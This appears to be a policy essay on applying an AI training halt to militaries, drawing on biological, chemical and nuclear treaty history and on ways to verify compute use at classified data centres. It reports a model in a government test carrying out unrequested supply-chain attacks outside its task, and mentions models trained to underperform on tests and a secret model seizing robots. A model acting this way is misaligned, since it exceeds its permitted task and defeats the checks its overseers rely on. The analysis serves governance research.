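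A commenter who favoured dismantling replied that a clever AI still needs factories, robots and weapons before it can defeat anyone. In a world with few computers and robots, a government would have to build these first, and its rivals would see the construction and could bomb it. Under Plan A the data centres and robots would already exist, so a secret model slightly better than the rest might take some of them over. The member had said it was not obvious which plan was safer in this respect.

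A covert programme might also be worth running even if it was likely to fail. On the AI Futures Project's blog, the reader who quoted the figure of less than 10% objected that China would benefit from the agreement anyway, because it would slow the United States down. The secret project would then be a low-risk extra bet. But China would also get that benefit by complying, and discovery of the project could end the agreement.

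## Can defensive research be told apart from prohibited research?

A government might not need to hide its AI research if it could do the same work openly and call it defence. Few governments would sign a halt that forbade all defensive research, meaning work whose stated purpose is protection against attack. Two treaties each ban a kind of weapon but permit research on protection against it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 separates permitted work from banned work by its purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also uses purpose, but adds limits on quantity and requires yearly declarations.

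### Purpose as the test for biological research

Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, members may never make or keep germs or toxins of types and in quantities that they cannot justify for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" (prophylactic means preventing disease). A laboratory may therefore keep anthrax to test a vaccine, but not to fill a bomb. Members may also never make or keep weapons or equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict".

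Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention does not mention research. Britain's draft of July 1969 would have banned research aimed at producing the forbidden items, and an earlier British paper proposed letting outsiders investigate suspicious work. The American and Soviet diplomats who wrote the final text dropped the word "research", according to Leitenberg's *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*.

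On 30 October 1969 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, asked a group of American officials how to tell offensive from defensive research. According to the minutes, in the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), Admiral Frank Vannoy, speaking for the military chiefs, said the country would need offensive weapons to test its defences. Edward Proctor of the CIA said a defensive programme would not prepare for mass production. Vincent McRae, from the White House science office, thought it would leave out engineering development. A Pentagon official said it was hard to draw any line between the two.

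Nixon's decision came less than a month later. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) confined biological work to research and development for defensive purposes, such as immunisation. It still allowed research into "those offensive aspects" that the country needed to study to know what defences it required. It did not list which experiments qualified, so a scientist who wanted to make a germ deadlier could argue that the army needed to know whether its vaccine would still work.

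Giving up the production plants did make a difference, because a state that kept only its research could not quickly build an arsenal. At the October meeting, a State Department official estimated that going from research to production would take two or three years from scratch. AI has no comparable delay, since anyone with a trained model can copy it in minutes.

Later officials disagreed about how much the treaty allowed. Enemark's *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* describes a 1975 memorandum that authorised "vulnerability studies". In 1989 the head of the US Army's main infectious disease laboratory told the Senate that the treaty prohibited research to make microbes more virulent, more stable or easier to spread. By the mid-2000s American agencies were doing or planning research in those areas. An official at a new biodefence centre summarised part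 of its work as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse", which would describe a weapons programme equally well.

### The American projects revealed in 2001

On 4 September 2001 the New York Times disclosed three secret American biodefence projects. Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001), in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*, reported that officials had justified all of them as ways to understand the threat:

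- *Clear Vision.* The CIA feared that somebody was selling a Soviet-designed bomblet, a small bomb that releases germs in a fine mist. Its spies could not find one to buy, so the agency built a copy without a fuse and had a contractor test how well it spread harmless substitutes.
- *Bacchus.* Pentagon experts assembled a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from commercial equipment, to see how easily terrorists could do it. Enemark says it produced two pounds of harmless bacteria, in particles small enough to inhale.
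- *Jefferson.* Russian scientists had created an anthrax strain that defeated Russia's own vaccine in hamsters. The Pentagon planned to recreate it, in a quantity of a gram or less, and test the American vaccine against it.

On the day of the disclosure, Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke told reporters that the Pentagon had not made the anthrax strain, according to the transcript in International Information Programs' *U.S Meeting Biological treaty Obligations, Defense Says* (2001). Enemark writes as though it had already done so.

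Lawyers at the CIA and the White House concluded that Clear Vision was legal because its purpose was defensive. A State Department official replied that the ban on weapons covered even a partial model of a bomb, whatever the reason for building it. Enemark makes the same argument from the wording of Article I, which has an exception for protective purposes in its clause on germs and toxins but not in its clause on weapons. The word "designed" also describes the object rather than its owner's intentions, just as a rifle is designed to fire bullets whatever its owner uses it for.

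On this reading, Clear Vision probably broke the treaty and Bacchus was questionable. Jefferson was the easiest to defend, because it involved a tiny amount of a germ that already existed. Enemark cites James Leonard, the treaty's chief American negotiator, as saying that the treaty was never meant to permit delivery devices for defensive purposes, but Leonard told the New York Times that the secret research was "foolish, but not illegal".

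Leonard objected mainly to the secrecy. He thought governments should do such experiments in the open, as evidence of a "clean heart". The Pentagon had not told even the White House about its germ factory. Some officials admitted that Washington would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had carried out the same three projects. A European official said in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001) that the projects would make it easier for other governments to pass off their own work as biodefence.

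*Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that negotiators received a draft protocol in April 2001 that would have required members to declare biodefence facilities and accept visits. The Bush administration rejected it that summer. Officials told Miller and colleagues that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason. Clarke denied this, though she also said the protocol would make it "very hard to do biodefense".

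### Why outsiders misjudge defensive work

Without declarations or inspections, other governments have to infer a programme's purpose from limited evidence. In 1993 an American military intelligence centre listed 40 features that might distinguish a germ weapons plant from a legitimate one. For example, a weapons plant keeps its air pressure low so that germs stay in, whereas a drug factory keeps it high so that contaminants stay out. But any laboratory that studies dangerous diseases also has to keep germs in. Leitenberg thinks the 40 features work reasonably well together, but that a single one may mean nothing.

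A German case shows how easily defensive research can be mistaken for offensive work. In June 2001 a campaign group, the Sunshine Project, accused the German army's laboratories of crossing into offensive research. Part of its evidence was a strain of the bacterium that causes tularemia, a dangerous disease, that carried genes for antibiotic resistance. A Swedish laboratory had supplied the strain with those genes already in it. They were ordinary research markers, which help scientists pick out the bacteria they have altered, and the antibiotics concerned were not the preferred treatments for tularemia.

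In a 1970 study Leitenberg concluded that offensive research could perhaps be separated from defensive research, but that the judgement depended largely on what one already believed about the country's programme as a whole. He later acknowledged that this was circular. An inspector of AI research would have the same difficulty. An inspector who trusted the defence ministry would see a model that breaks into computers as a way of testing security, while one who didn't would see it as a weapon.

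Formal complaints have not settled such arguments either. In 2022 Russia accused Ukraine and the United States of violating the treaty through biological research in Ukraine. *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (2022) reports that a special meeting of members reached no consensus on whether the complaint had merit. The purpose rule has at least made it impossible to defend a biological arsenal openly. But the Soviet Union and Iraq both built arsenals while insisting that their work was defensive, and the rule gave nobody a way to prove otherwise.

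### Quantities and declarations in the chemical treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention also permits protective work, such as testing gas masks and antidotes. Its strictest rules apply to Schedule 1, a list of nerve agents, blister agents and other chemicals that have very few peaceful uses. The convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* limits each state to holding one tonne of these chemicals at any time, and acquiring one tonne a year, for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes combined.

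Most production must happen at a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres. One other facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes. A state must describe a new facility to the treaty's inspectors at least 180 days before it opens, and report every year what the facility made and used.

The annex treats protective work more strictly than medicine in one respect. A hospital or university laboratory may make less than 100 grams a year without declaring it, but a laboratory that makes the same amount for protective purposes must declare it. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, exempts military uses of AI while regulating its use in hospitals.

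The one-tonne limit works because chemical warfare takes a lot of chemicals. At the 1969 meeting Admiral Vannoy told Kissinger that an adequate capability would require 8 tons per division per day. A tonne would last one division about three hours, yet it is ample for testing masks. Inspectors can check the limit without knowing why a state wants the chemicals, because even a dishonest state could not fight much of a war with one tonne, though it could still kill a great many civilians.

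Britain, for example, has one declared Schedule 1 facility, at the Porton Down defence laboratory, which international inspectors visited in 2025. That April the government also submitted its yearly report on chemical defence, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Eleven organisations received licences to use Schedule 1 chemicals for medicine or research. These licences help the government keep the national total of these chemicals below a tonne.

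The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, counted 28 declared Schedule 1 facilities in 24 countries at the end of 2024 (OPCW, 2025). By then its members had destroyed all their declared chemical weapons stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes. But declarations can be incomplete. Syria joined in 2013 and later amended its first declaration 20 times, adding a production plant and four research sites it had left out. At the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 problems the OPCW had raised with Syria's declaration remained unresolved (OPCW, 2025).

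Honest states can also be careless about reporting. According to OPCW (2026), only 72 states met the March 2026 deadline for reporting on the previous year, down from 76 a year earlier.

Lists of forbidden items also go out of date. The members first amended theirs in 2019, when they added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical, according to OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). The additions included Novichok nerve agents, which attackers had used in Salisbury, England, the year before. The treaty already banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, but until 2019 a state did not have to declare small amounts of Novichok made for protective research. The purpose rule covers new chemicals that the list misses, but the list is still useful because it gives inspectors specific chemicals to count.

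### Four tests for a model that finds software flaws

Suppose that during a halt a defence ministry wants a model to find and repair flaws in software. The model reads a program and guesses where the program might fail, for instance by accepting a message longer than the space set aside for it. The model then writes such a message, runs the program and sees whether it crashes. If it does, the model writes a repair. An attacker follows the same steps but writes an exploit (code that uses the flaw to take control of the computer) instead of a repair.

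The drafters of a halt could judge the ministry's work by its stated purpose, its training compute, the model's measured capability or who may use the model. The table is based on a compute ceiling below what was used to train today's largest models, and a capability limit at the level of the best model that existed when the halt began.

| What the ministry does | Stated purpose | Training compute | Measured capability | Approved users |
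|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains a very large new model, only to repair software | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden if it beats existing models | Permitted |
| Invents a cheaper method and trains an equally good model under the ceiling | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden if it beats existing models | Permitted |
| Claims to repair software but uses an old model to attack | Forbidden, if anyone finds out | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

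A rule based on purpose would let the ministry train a model of any size. Even a model that wrote working exploits would have a defensive explanation, because programmers often want proof that a flaw is real before they work on it. The CIA gave a similar reason for building a bomblet. Drafters could borrow Enemark's reading of "designed" and forbid attack software outright, such as tools for hiding inside a foreign network. That would cover specialised tools but not a general model that can write them on request.

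How the ministry handles the flaws it finds is better evidence of its purpose than its statements are. If it wants to protect people, it will normally tell the software's maker, so that everyone gets the repair, but if it wants to attack, it will keep the flaw secret. American agencies do both, and have a formal process for deciding which flaws to disclose. Inspectors could run the ministry's model on a program the ministry had studied and check whether it found flaws that the ministry had never reported. But this would reveal unrepaired flaws to the inspectors, and it would not help with programs that the ministry had studied in secret.

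Compute is much easier to measure than intent. Like the one-tonne rule, a compute ceiling applies whatever the purpose. It would stop the ministry from training a very large model to repair hospital systems. Adapting an existing model to attack those systems takes so little compute that the ceiling would allow it.

The ceiling would also limit an attack less than the one-tonne rule does, because a ministry can copy a legal model onto as many computers as it has, while an army's tonne of nerve agent runs out with use. Models are more like germs in this respect, since germs also multiply from a small sample, and the biological treaty sets no fixed limit on quantity.

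A ceiling also doesn't cover better training methods, so MIRI's draft restricts research on them too. Under *Article VIII* of the sister draft from If Anyone Builds It, an international body would ban some of this research and monitor the rest, whatever its purpose. The rule would therefore apply to the ministry if it invented a more efficient way to train its model, even if it only wanted to repair software. This avoids arguments about intent, but someone still has to decide whether a new technique helps only with software flaws or with AI in general.

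Testing a model's abilities would catch a dangerous model even if it took little compute to train. Testers can plant flaws in programs and count how many the model finds, or ask it to break into a practice network. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, takes roughly this approach. A model reaches the framework's "Critical" level for cyber security if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

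But a high score does not show whether the model is for attack or defence, since both depend on finding flaws. The final score also comes only after training, when the ministry may already have copied the model. A dishonest ministry could train the model to do badly on the test. Even an honest one might have search tools that the testers lack, so the model could perform better in use than in the test. And as with Schedule 1, somebody would have to keep updating the tests.

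### Approved users in 2026

In practice, developers and governments in 2026 mostly drew the line according to who the user was. On 1 September OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber security. It said only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI said it planned to expand access and loosen the cyber safeguards through its Daybreak programme.

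Governments now both test and use such models. The US National Security Agency runs voluntary tests, and NATO uses OpenAI's models for cyber defence. Restricted access lets a bank's security team use the models to find holes in its own systems, while a criminal with an ordinary account gets a refusal.

But checking the user does not guarantee that the model will stay within its task. Britain's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside its task without being asked to. Such an attack reaches a victim through software that the victim trusts. The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. An approved defender could therefore set off an attack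 by accident.

Approving users also works much better against criminals than between rival states. OpenAI may regard NATO as a trustworthy defender, but Russia's generals do not. If each government decides who counts as a defender on its own territory, it will approve its own armed forces. And because the rule applies to finished models, it doesn't limit what a developer may train.

National licensing could still be useful as part of a wider agreement. Britain decides who may use Schedule 1 chemicals, but the Chemical Weapons Convention limits how much the country may have in total. Under a halt, each government could similarly choose who used powerful models for defence, as long as an international limit applied to the training of new ones.

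### Does defence need new models?

The strongest reason to let armed forces keep training AI models is that a rival might do so in secret. Suppose a country's software contains 1,000 serious flaws, and the best legal model finds 800 of them, which defenders repair. If a covert programme then builds a model that can find 950, including the same 800, it can exploit 150 flaws that the defenders' model missed. The defenders would need a model at least as good to find those flaws first.

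Supporters of this view can also point to Project Jefferson, in which the Pentagon wanted to find out whether its vaccine would work against the new anthrax before soldiers faced it in a war. A ministry might likewise want to build the model it expects an enemy to have and test its own networks against it. This is Admiral Vannoy's argument that a country needs offensive weapons to test its defences. Applied to AI, it would justify training any model that a rival might conceivably be training, so a halt would prohibit very little.

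One argument for making do with existing models is that a halt would hold back attackers too, leaving criminals and law-abiding states with nothing better than the defenders have. Defenders would also have an advantage because they usually have a program's source code and can repair it, while attackers often have to work from the finished product.

They can also get more out of an old model by using it repeatedly. If a model has a chance $q$ of noticing a particular flaw each time it reads a program, its chance of finding the flaw in $n$ independent readings is

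$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If a model detects a flaw in one of every 20 readings on average, it has about a 95% chance of finding it within 60 readings. If it detects the flaw only once in 1,000 readings, it needs about 3,000 to have the same chance. A program with ten million lines of code might be 100 million tokens long. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B could read it 3,000 times in about a week on 1,000 H100s. Writing out the model's reasoning would take longer, but none of this computation would count as training.

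Repeated readings will not help if the model makes the same mistake every time, and it may be unable to find some flaws. Attackers can run the old model just as often, but defenders could have used it to find and repair the same flaws first.

A better model also cannot make people install security updates. Many organisations take weeks or months to update their systems, and some old equipment is never updated. If attackers mostly use flaws that already have a fix, a government would gain more from getting fixes installed faster than from training another model. This argument is weaker when the attacker is a foreign intelligence service, which has the resources to look for flaws that nobody else has found.

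The need for new models depends mainly on how likely a covert programme is and how far ahead it could get. A government that trusts the inspectors can defend itself with old models for some time, but one that expects its rivals to cheat will want a new model. Its rivals will then have no good way to tell whether that model is only for defence.

The chemical treaty's single small facility suggests a compromise. Members could allow one larger defensive model, trained at a declared site with foreign monitors present, and give every member a copy. Nobody would gain a secret advantage, and defenders everywhere could use the model to repair their software. But every member would also receive a better tool for attack, and countries slow to install repairs would be worse off than before.

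## Would armed forces accept inspection?

Most ways of applying a halt to armed forces, including a shared defensive model, would require foreign monitors at military sites. Defence ministries have usually refused such visits because inspectors might learn things that an enemy could use, but rivals have occasionally agreed on ways to check each other.

### The trade-off between assurance and secrecy

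In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals seldom limit their weapons when an arms race costs both of them money. They think the real obstacle is that inspectors learn more than they need to verify compliance. A government could end its rival's fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, by allowing inspections. But an inspector who visits a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

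A deal with inspections must therefore give inspectors enough access that cheating is not worth the risk, but not so much that their government would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. No such deal is possible if adequate assurance requires more access than the host can safely allow.

Their mathematical model shows how much monitoring the first condition requires. Leaving out a discount for later gains, a state has no reason to cheat in secret if

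$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \ \ge\ \lambda B - k$$

Here $\lambda$ is the chance that a secret arms effort succeeds in a given period, and $\tau$ is the chance that monitors catch an effort that has not yet succeeded. $S$ is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, $B$ is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapon than after punishment, and $k$ is the cost of the effort. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. If $S$ is 10, $B$ is 40, $k$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is 10%, $\tau$ needs to be at least 22%. If $\lambda$ doubles to 20%, $\tau$ needs to be at least 63%. Better training methods could raise a hidden AI programme's chance of success this much.

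The model also implies that if inspections revealed only whether the host state was complying, rivals could always make a deal, however tempting the forbidden weapon. The host could keep allowing more access until cheating was no longer worthwhile. The military value of AI would then not rule out a halt by itself, though it would increase the access that inspectors need. But this result assumes that a state caught cheating is punished, which did not happen when Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles.

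Some weapons can be limited without inspectors. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so the powers that limited them in 1922 could rely on spies and newspapers. Aircraft were harder to limit, because a factory could switch quickly from civilian planes to bombers. Britain opposed inspections in the early 1930s partly because inspectors would have seen how low its military stocks were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". A defence ministry whose AI was worse than its rivals believed would have a similar reason to keep inspectors out.

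According to Coe and Vaynman, the trade-off is worst when permitted and forbidden work look alike and when the site holds unrelated secrets. A classified data centre has both problems, since the same chips can train a banned model or sort intelligence reports.

Daley argues that with AI, improving one side of the trade-off can worsen the other. Suppose a data centre reports only its total chip use each week. A rival's AI could combine those totals with satellite images, job advertisements and power use to work out when the next model will be ready. The host would then want to report less, which would leave the rival less certain and lead it to ask for more access. The host also has to worry about what future AI systems might extract from records its rival has stored. Politicians who oppose the deal can point to any remaining doubt and demand stricter checks, which makes the host more afraid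 of spying.

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) similarly warns that better monitoring technology does not always make arms control easier. Daley's loop is a plausible prediction but an untested one, because nobody has yet tried to inspect AI development under a treaty. Older treaties give some idea of how strong the effect might be.

### Three inspections or seven

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and the United States followed within days. The talks continued, but underground tests were hard to identify because a small explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The United States therefore wanted the right to send teams to the sites of suspicious tremors.

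The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, often said that three inspections a year would be enough and that any more would amount to spying, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The Americans at first insisted on twelve to twenty. In late 1962 the Soviets came to believe that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered two to four. Dean, who had spoken informally and without an interpreter, maintained that he had said eight to ten.

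Kennedy (1963) tried to address the fear of spying in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*. He offered to accept any reasonable precautions while the Soviets took inspectors to a site, as long as the inspectors could confirm their location and move freely within a small area. He admitted that a tremor might come from the same place as a highly sensitive defence installation, which he called "a real problem". He said that some arrangement could surely be found, but did not suggest one.

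By April 1963 the Americans and British were asking for seven inspections. In a joint letter to Khrushchev, preserved in *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote that the gap between three and seven "should not be impossible to resolve". They mentioned the idea of a quota covering several years, which inspectors could use more flexibly. They also wanted to settle how inspections would work before fixing the number, while Khrushchev wanted to fix the number first.

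The two figures, seven inspections and three, had little to do with science, and Daley describes both as political judgements. If there were 70 unexplained tremors in a year and one was a secret test, seven inspections chosen at random would have a 10% chance of finding it and three would have a 4% chance. Inspectors who picked the most suspicious tremors would do better, but no calculation could determine how much doubt was acceptable.

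In July Kennedy sent Averell Harriman, a former ambassador to Moscow, to finish the talks. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev began by withdrawing even the two or three inspections he had accepted before. When Harriman assured him that the United States did not intend to spy, Khrushchev said this was like a cat promising to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room with the cat, but Khrushchev replied that it would take the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

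The two sides then quickly agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could monitor from outside the other's territory. They signed the treaty on 5 August 1963, and the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. That month American officials began preparing larger underground tests, and both superpowers kept testing underground until around 1990.

This fits Coe and Vaynman's theory well, since the governments kept only the part of the ban that needed no inspectors. But secrecy may not have been the only reason. The American military had wanted to resume testing, and Soviet negotiators said that their country had to catch up. A government that wants to keep a weapon can use the fear of spies as an excuse. An AI agreement that followed this precedent would cover huge new data centres, which satellites can see, but not existing classified sites.

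### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites, so the discovery of its secret programme in 1991 was embarrassing. According to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol*, some of the hidden work had taken place at inspected facilities, in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited.

Under its standard agreements, the IAEA could already ask for a special inspection if a state's information was inadequate. For two decades, however, it had concentrated on checking declared material at declared facilities, one site at a time. After 1991 its governing board confirmed that inspectors should also check whether a declaration was complete, and the agency began to assess each country's nuclear activities as a whole.

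In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol. States that accept it must give inspectors more information and access to more places, including any building on a declared nuclear site. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. They can take swabs to look for traces of nuclear material, and the host can ask for managed access to protect sensitive information. The protocol is voluntary, as the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional Protocol Adopted* notes, and about 140 states have brought it into force. Iran, which most worried the inspectors, applied it for a few years but stopped in 2021.

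The IAEA's wider powers are encouraging for a halt on AI development, because states gave inspectors more access after the old rules failed. But the new rules took six years to write, and governments acted only after a war had exposed the programme. AI monitors who inspected only the server hall a ministry had declared could miss a hidden programme, as the IAEA did.

Iraq's later dispute with UN inspectors had a much worse result. After the 1991 war, inspectors had the right to search the country for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq obstructed many of their visits, and American officials took this as evidence that it was hiding weapons. But Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003 and found no such weapons.

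Coe and Vaynman, relying partly on recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings, argue that he obstructed weapons inspectors to protect himself. The United States was trying to organise his overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The presidential palaces were large enough to hide a weapons programme, but Saddam also lived in them. The security organisation that had concealed the weapons was also in charge of his bodyguards. Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at such sites, which were the most important to inspect but also where inspectors could do Saddam the most harm. Other investigators thought he wanted to keep Iran uncertain about his weapons, but Coe and Vaynman reject that explanation.

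If Coe and Vaynman are right, a ministry that bars inspectors from a classified data centre may be hiding a banned model or only its war plans, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which. They suggest giving access to a third party that reveals only whether the host is complying. If both sides trusted the third party, this would remove the trade-off between checking compliance and protecting military secrets. But the CIA infiltrated the United Nations teams that inspected Iraq.

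### Fuel that inspectors do not follow

Nuclear safeguards allow a state to withdraw submarine fuel from inspection while the fuel is in use, because measuring it could reveal military secrets about how the submarine performs.

A state cannot exempt nuclear material from inspection simply by calling it military. It must first make an arrangement with the IAEA, covering timing, procedures and reports, and promise not to use the material in a bomb. It must tell the agency the total quantity and composition of the uninspected material, and inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The IAEA has no right to approve the military activity or to obtain classified knowledge of it.

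No state has yet withdrawn fuel under these rules, so nobody knows how well they would work. Australia, which plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help, and Brazil, which is developing its own, have been discussing arrangements with the IAEA. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as roughly enough for a bomb, so a reactor loaded with 250 kilograms would take the equivalent of ten bombs out of inspectors' sight, possibly for decades.

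The same approach could let a defence ministry report how many AI chips it had withdrawn from monitoring, for how long and for what general purpose, without revealing the work itself. But chips are easier to misuse than submarine fuel. A navy that wanted to make a bomb would have to take the fuel out of the reactor and process it, and inspectors could later find that some was missing. A chip can switch from sorting intelligence reports to training a banned model within minutes and look no different afterwards, so the ministry could keep the model even if it returned every chip on time.

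### Inspections that nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest inspection rule of any major arms treaty. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility on the other's territory, including military bases. Scher notes that the accused state has no right to refuse, but that no member has ever used the procedure.

The treaty's executive council can stop a request only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours, whereas MIRI's draft would let either the United States or China block an inspection. Under the treaty, the host gets at least 12 hours' warning before the inspectors enter the country, and has up to 108 hours after they arrive to let them into the site. While they wait, the inspectors can watch the exits and check vehicles. Once inside, they have up to 84 hours unless the host agrees to more.

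Under managed access, the host's staff may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They can also limit chemical tests to checking whether a listed chemical is present, and ask inspectors to choose a few buildings at random instead of entering all of them. A host that hides something must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is not cheating.

Nobody has asked for such an inspection, possibly because of the risks to the accuser. It might have to reveal how its spies found the site. If the inspectors found nothing, the accused state would look innocent, even if it had moved the evidence. The accused state might also demand an inspection in return. Governments may therefore find the rule too risky to use, or the rule may be deterring cheats. It is unclear from the record which is true.

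Great powers have not fully accepted the rule either. The American law that implements the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the treaty contains no such exception. The Senate also required that samples taken in the United States not go to foreign laboratories. If other countries made the same exceptions for AI, inspections would fail at the sites where a covert programme was most likely.

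The timetable would suit AI badly in any case. A nerve agent leaves traces on walls and in drains that a laboratory can find long afterwards. But a ministry with four or five days' notice could copy its AI model elsewhere, delete the files and restart the chips on permitted work. Inspectors would need records from before they arrived, so monitoring would have to run continuously rather than start only after an accusation.

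### Showing compliance and nothing else

Washington and Moscow dealt with a similar problem in the 1980s, when they negotiated a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles. The missiles travelled on mobile launchers, so satellites could not count them reliably. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time, and Moscow refused. American officials then realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors might see stealth technology and radar. The CIA recommended doing without inspections.

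The treaty eventually signed in 1987 was much less intrusive. Coe and Vaynman describe a sensor at a Soviet missile factory that could show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing details of permitted ones. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* explains that this was difficult because the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 had identical first stages. American officials knew that the Soviets could still hide some violations, but thought the risk was acceptable.

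Soviet leaders also came to believe that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that visits might embarrass the military but would not weaken the country. This suggests that military opposition is not decisive if political leaders want an agreement. However, the inspections ended in 2001, and the United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

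The missile treaty is a counterexample to Daley's loop, because the two sides reached agreement by asking for less access. Help Net Security argues that AI is different, since arms control methods cannot confirm what a model will do. That would be a serious problem for a treaty on how military AI behaves. A ceiling on training requires much less, because monitors only need to know how much computing a run used. Daley calls the aim "filterability", meaning that the host can prove this one fact and check that nothing else leaks. He cites work that has measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but says it remains conjecture whether this can be done against a hostile state.

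One proposal is to fit a secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor would take occasional snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the work the owner had declared, and report whether they matched. An enclosure could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. In June 2026 Scher still listed checks on chip use among methods needing significant research. Some Nvidia chips already have a secure mode that can run code both sides have approved without showing either side's data to the other. Scher and Thiergart doubt it would withstand an attack by a well-equipped state.

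A second proposal is to rerun some of the declared work. The data centre would keep a record of each job and immediately send monitors a hash, a short code calculated from the record. The hash does not reveal the contents, but any later change to the record would produce a different hash. Monitors would then pick some jobs at random, rerun them on other chips and check whether the results matched. They would have to allow for tiny differences, because chips can round numbers differently when they do the same sum in another order. The reruns would have to take place in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

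Whistleblowing requires no new technology. Scher proposes rewards, asylum and anonymous channels, and wants leaders to declare publicly that taking part in a covert project is a serious offence, even under orders. In 1973 the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, gave a comparable order when he told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Those reports went to the director, but an employee of a secret AI project would have to report to a foreign or international body, which is a crime under most secrecy laws. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. Countries that join a halt would have to change those laws and accept that rival intelligence services might try to recruit people who use the reporting channel.

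| Method | What monitors would learn | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Managed access | How many chips a declared site has and how they are connected | In use at nuclear sites and written into the chemical treaty, but no AI agreement provides for it |
| Protected whistleblowers and interviews | Whether staff know of hidden work | Technically ready, but secrecy laws would have to change |
| Slow cables between groups of chips | That the groups cannot easily train one model together | Probably possible with small changes to existing equipment |
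| Secure processors beside chips | Whether the chips did the declared work | Research |
| Rerunning a sample of jobs | Whether the records are true | Research, and dependent on a data centre that both sides trust |

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, warns that verification problems could make an AI agreement infeasible even if states agreed on the rules. The table partly supports this warning, because nobody can yet use the methods that would check a military site most closely while revealing the least about its work.

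### Checking a classified data centre

Suppose a halt bans training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, as MIRI's draft does, and a defence ministry uses 2,000 H100s to run existing models on intelligence reports. Before the first inspection, staff would log off and cover their screens. Inspectors would then count the chips, trace the cables, seal the cabinets and install cameras that showed the doors and equipment but no documents.

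They could then use slow cables to hinder training. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. This especially suits a classified site because inspectors can check it without reading any code. But at the 40% use assumed earlier, a single group could still exceed the ceiling in about 226 days, so monitors would also need to know what the chips were doing.

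For this they could count chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip working for an hour. A run of $10^{24}$ FLOP takes

$$\frac{10^{24}}{10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 3600} \approx 690{,}000\ \text{chip-hours}$$

The site has about 17.5 million chip-hours a year, so a banned run could fit into 4% of them. Monitors would have to account for at least 96% of the year's computing. Power meters could confirm that chips declared idle really were idle, and monitors would have to check the remaining records by sampling.

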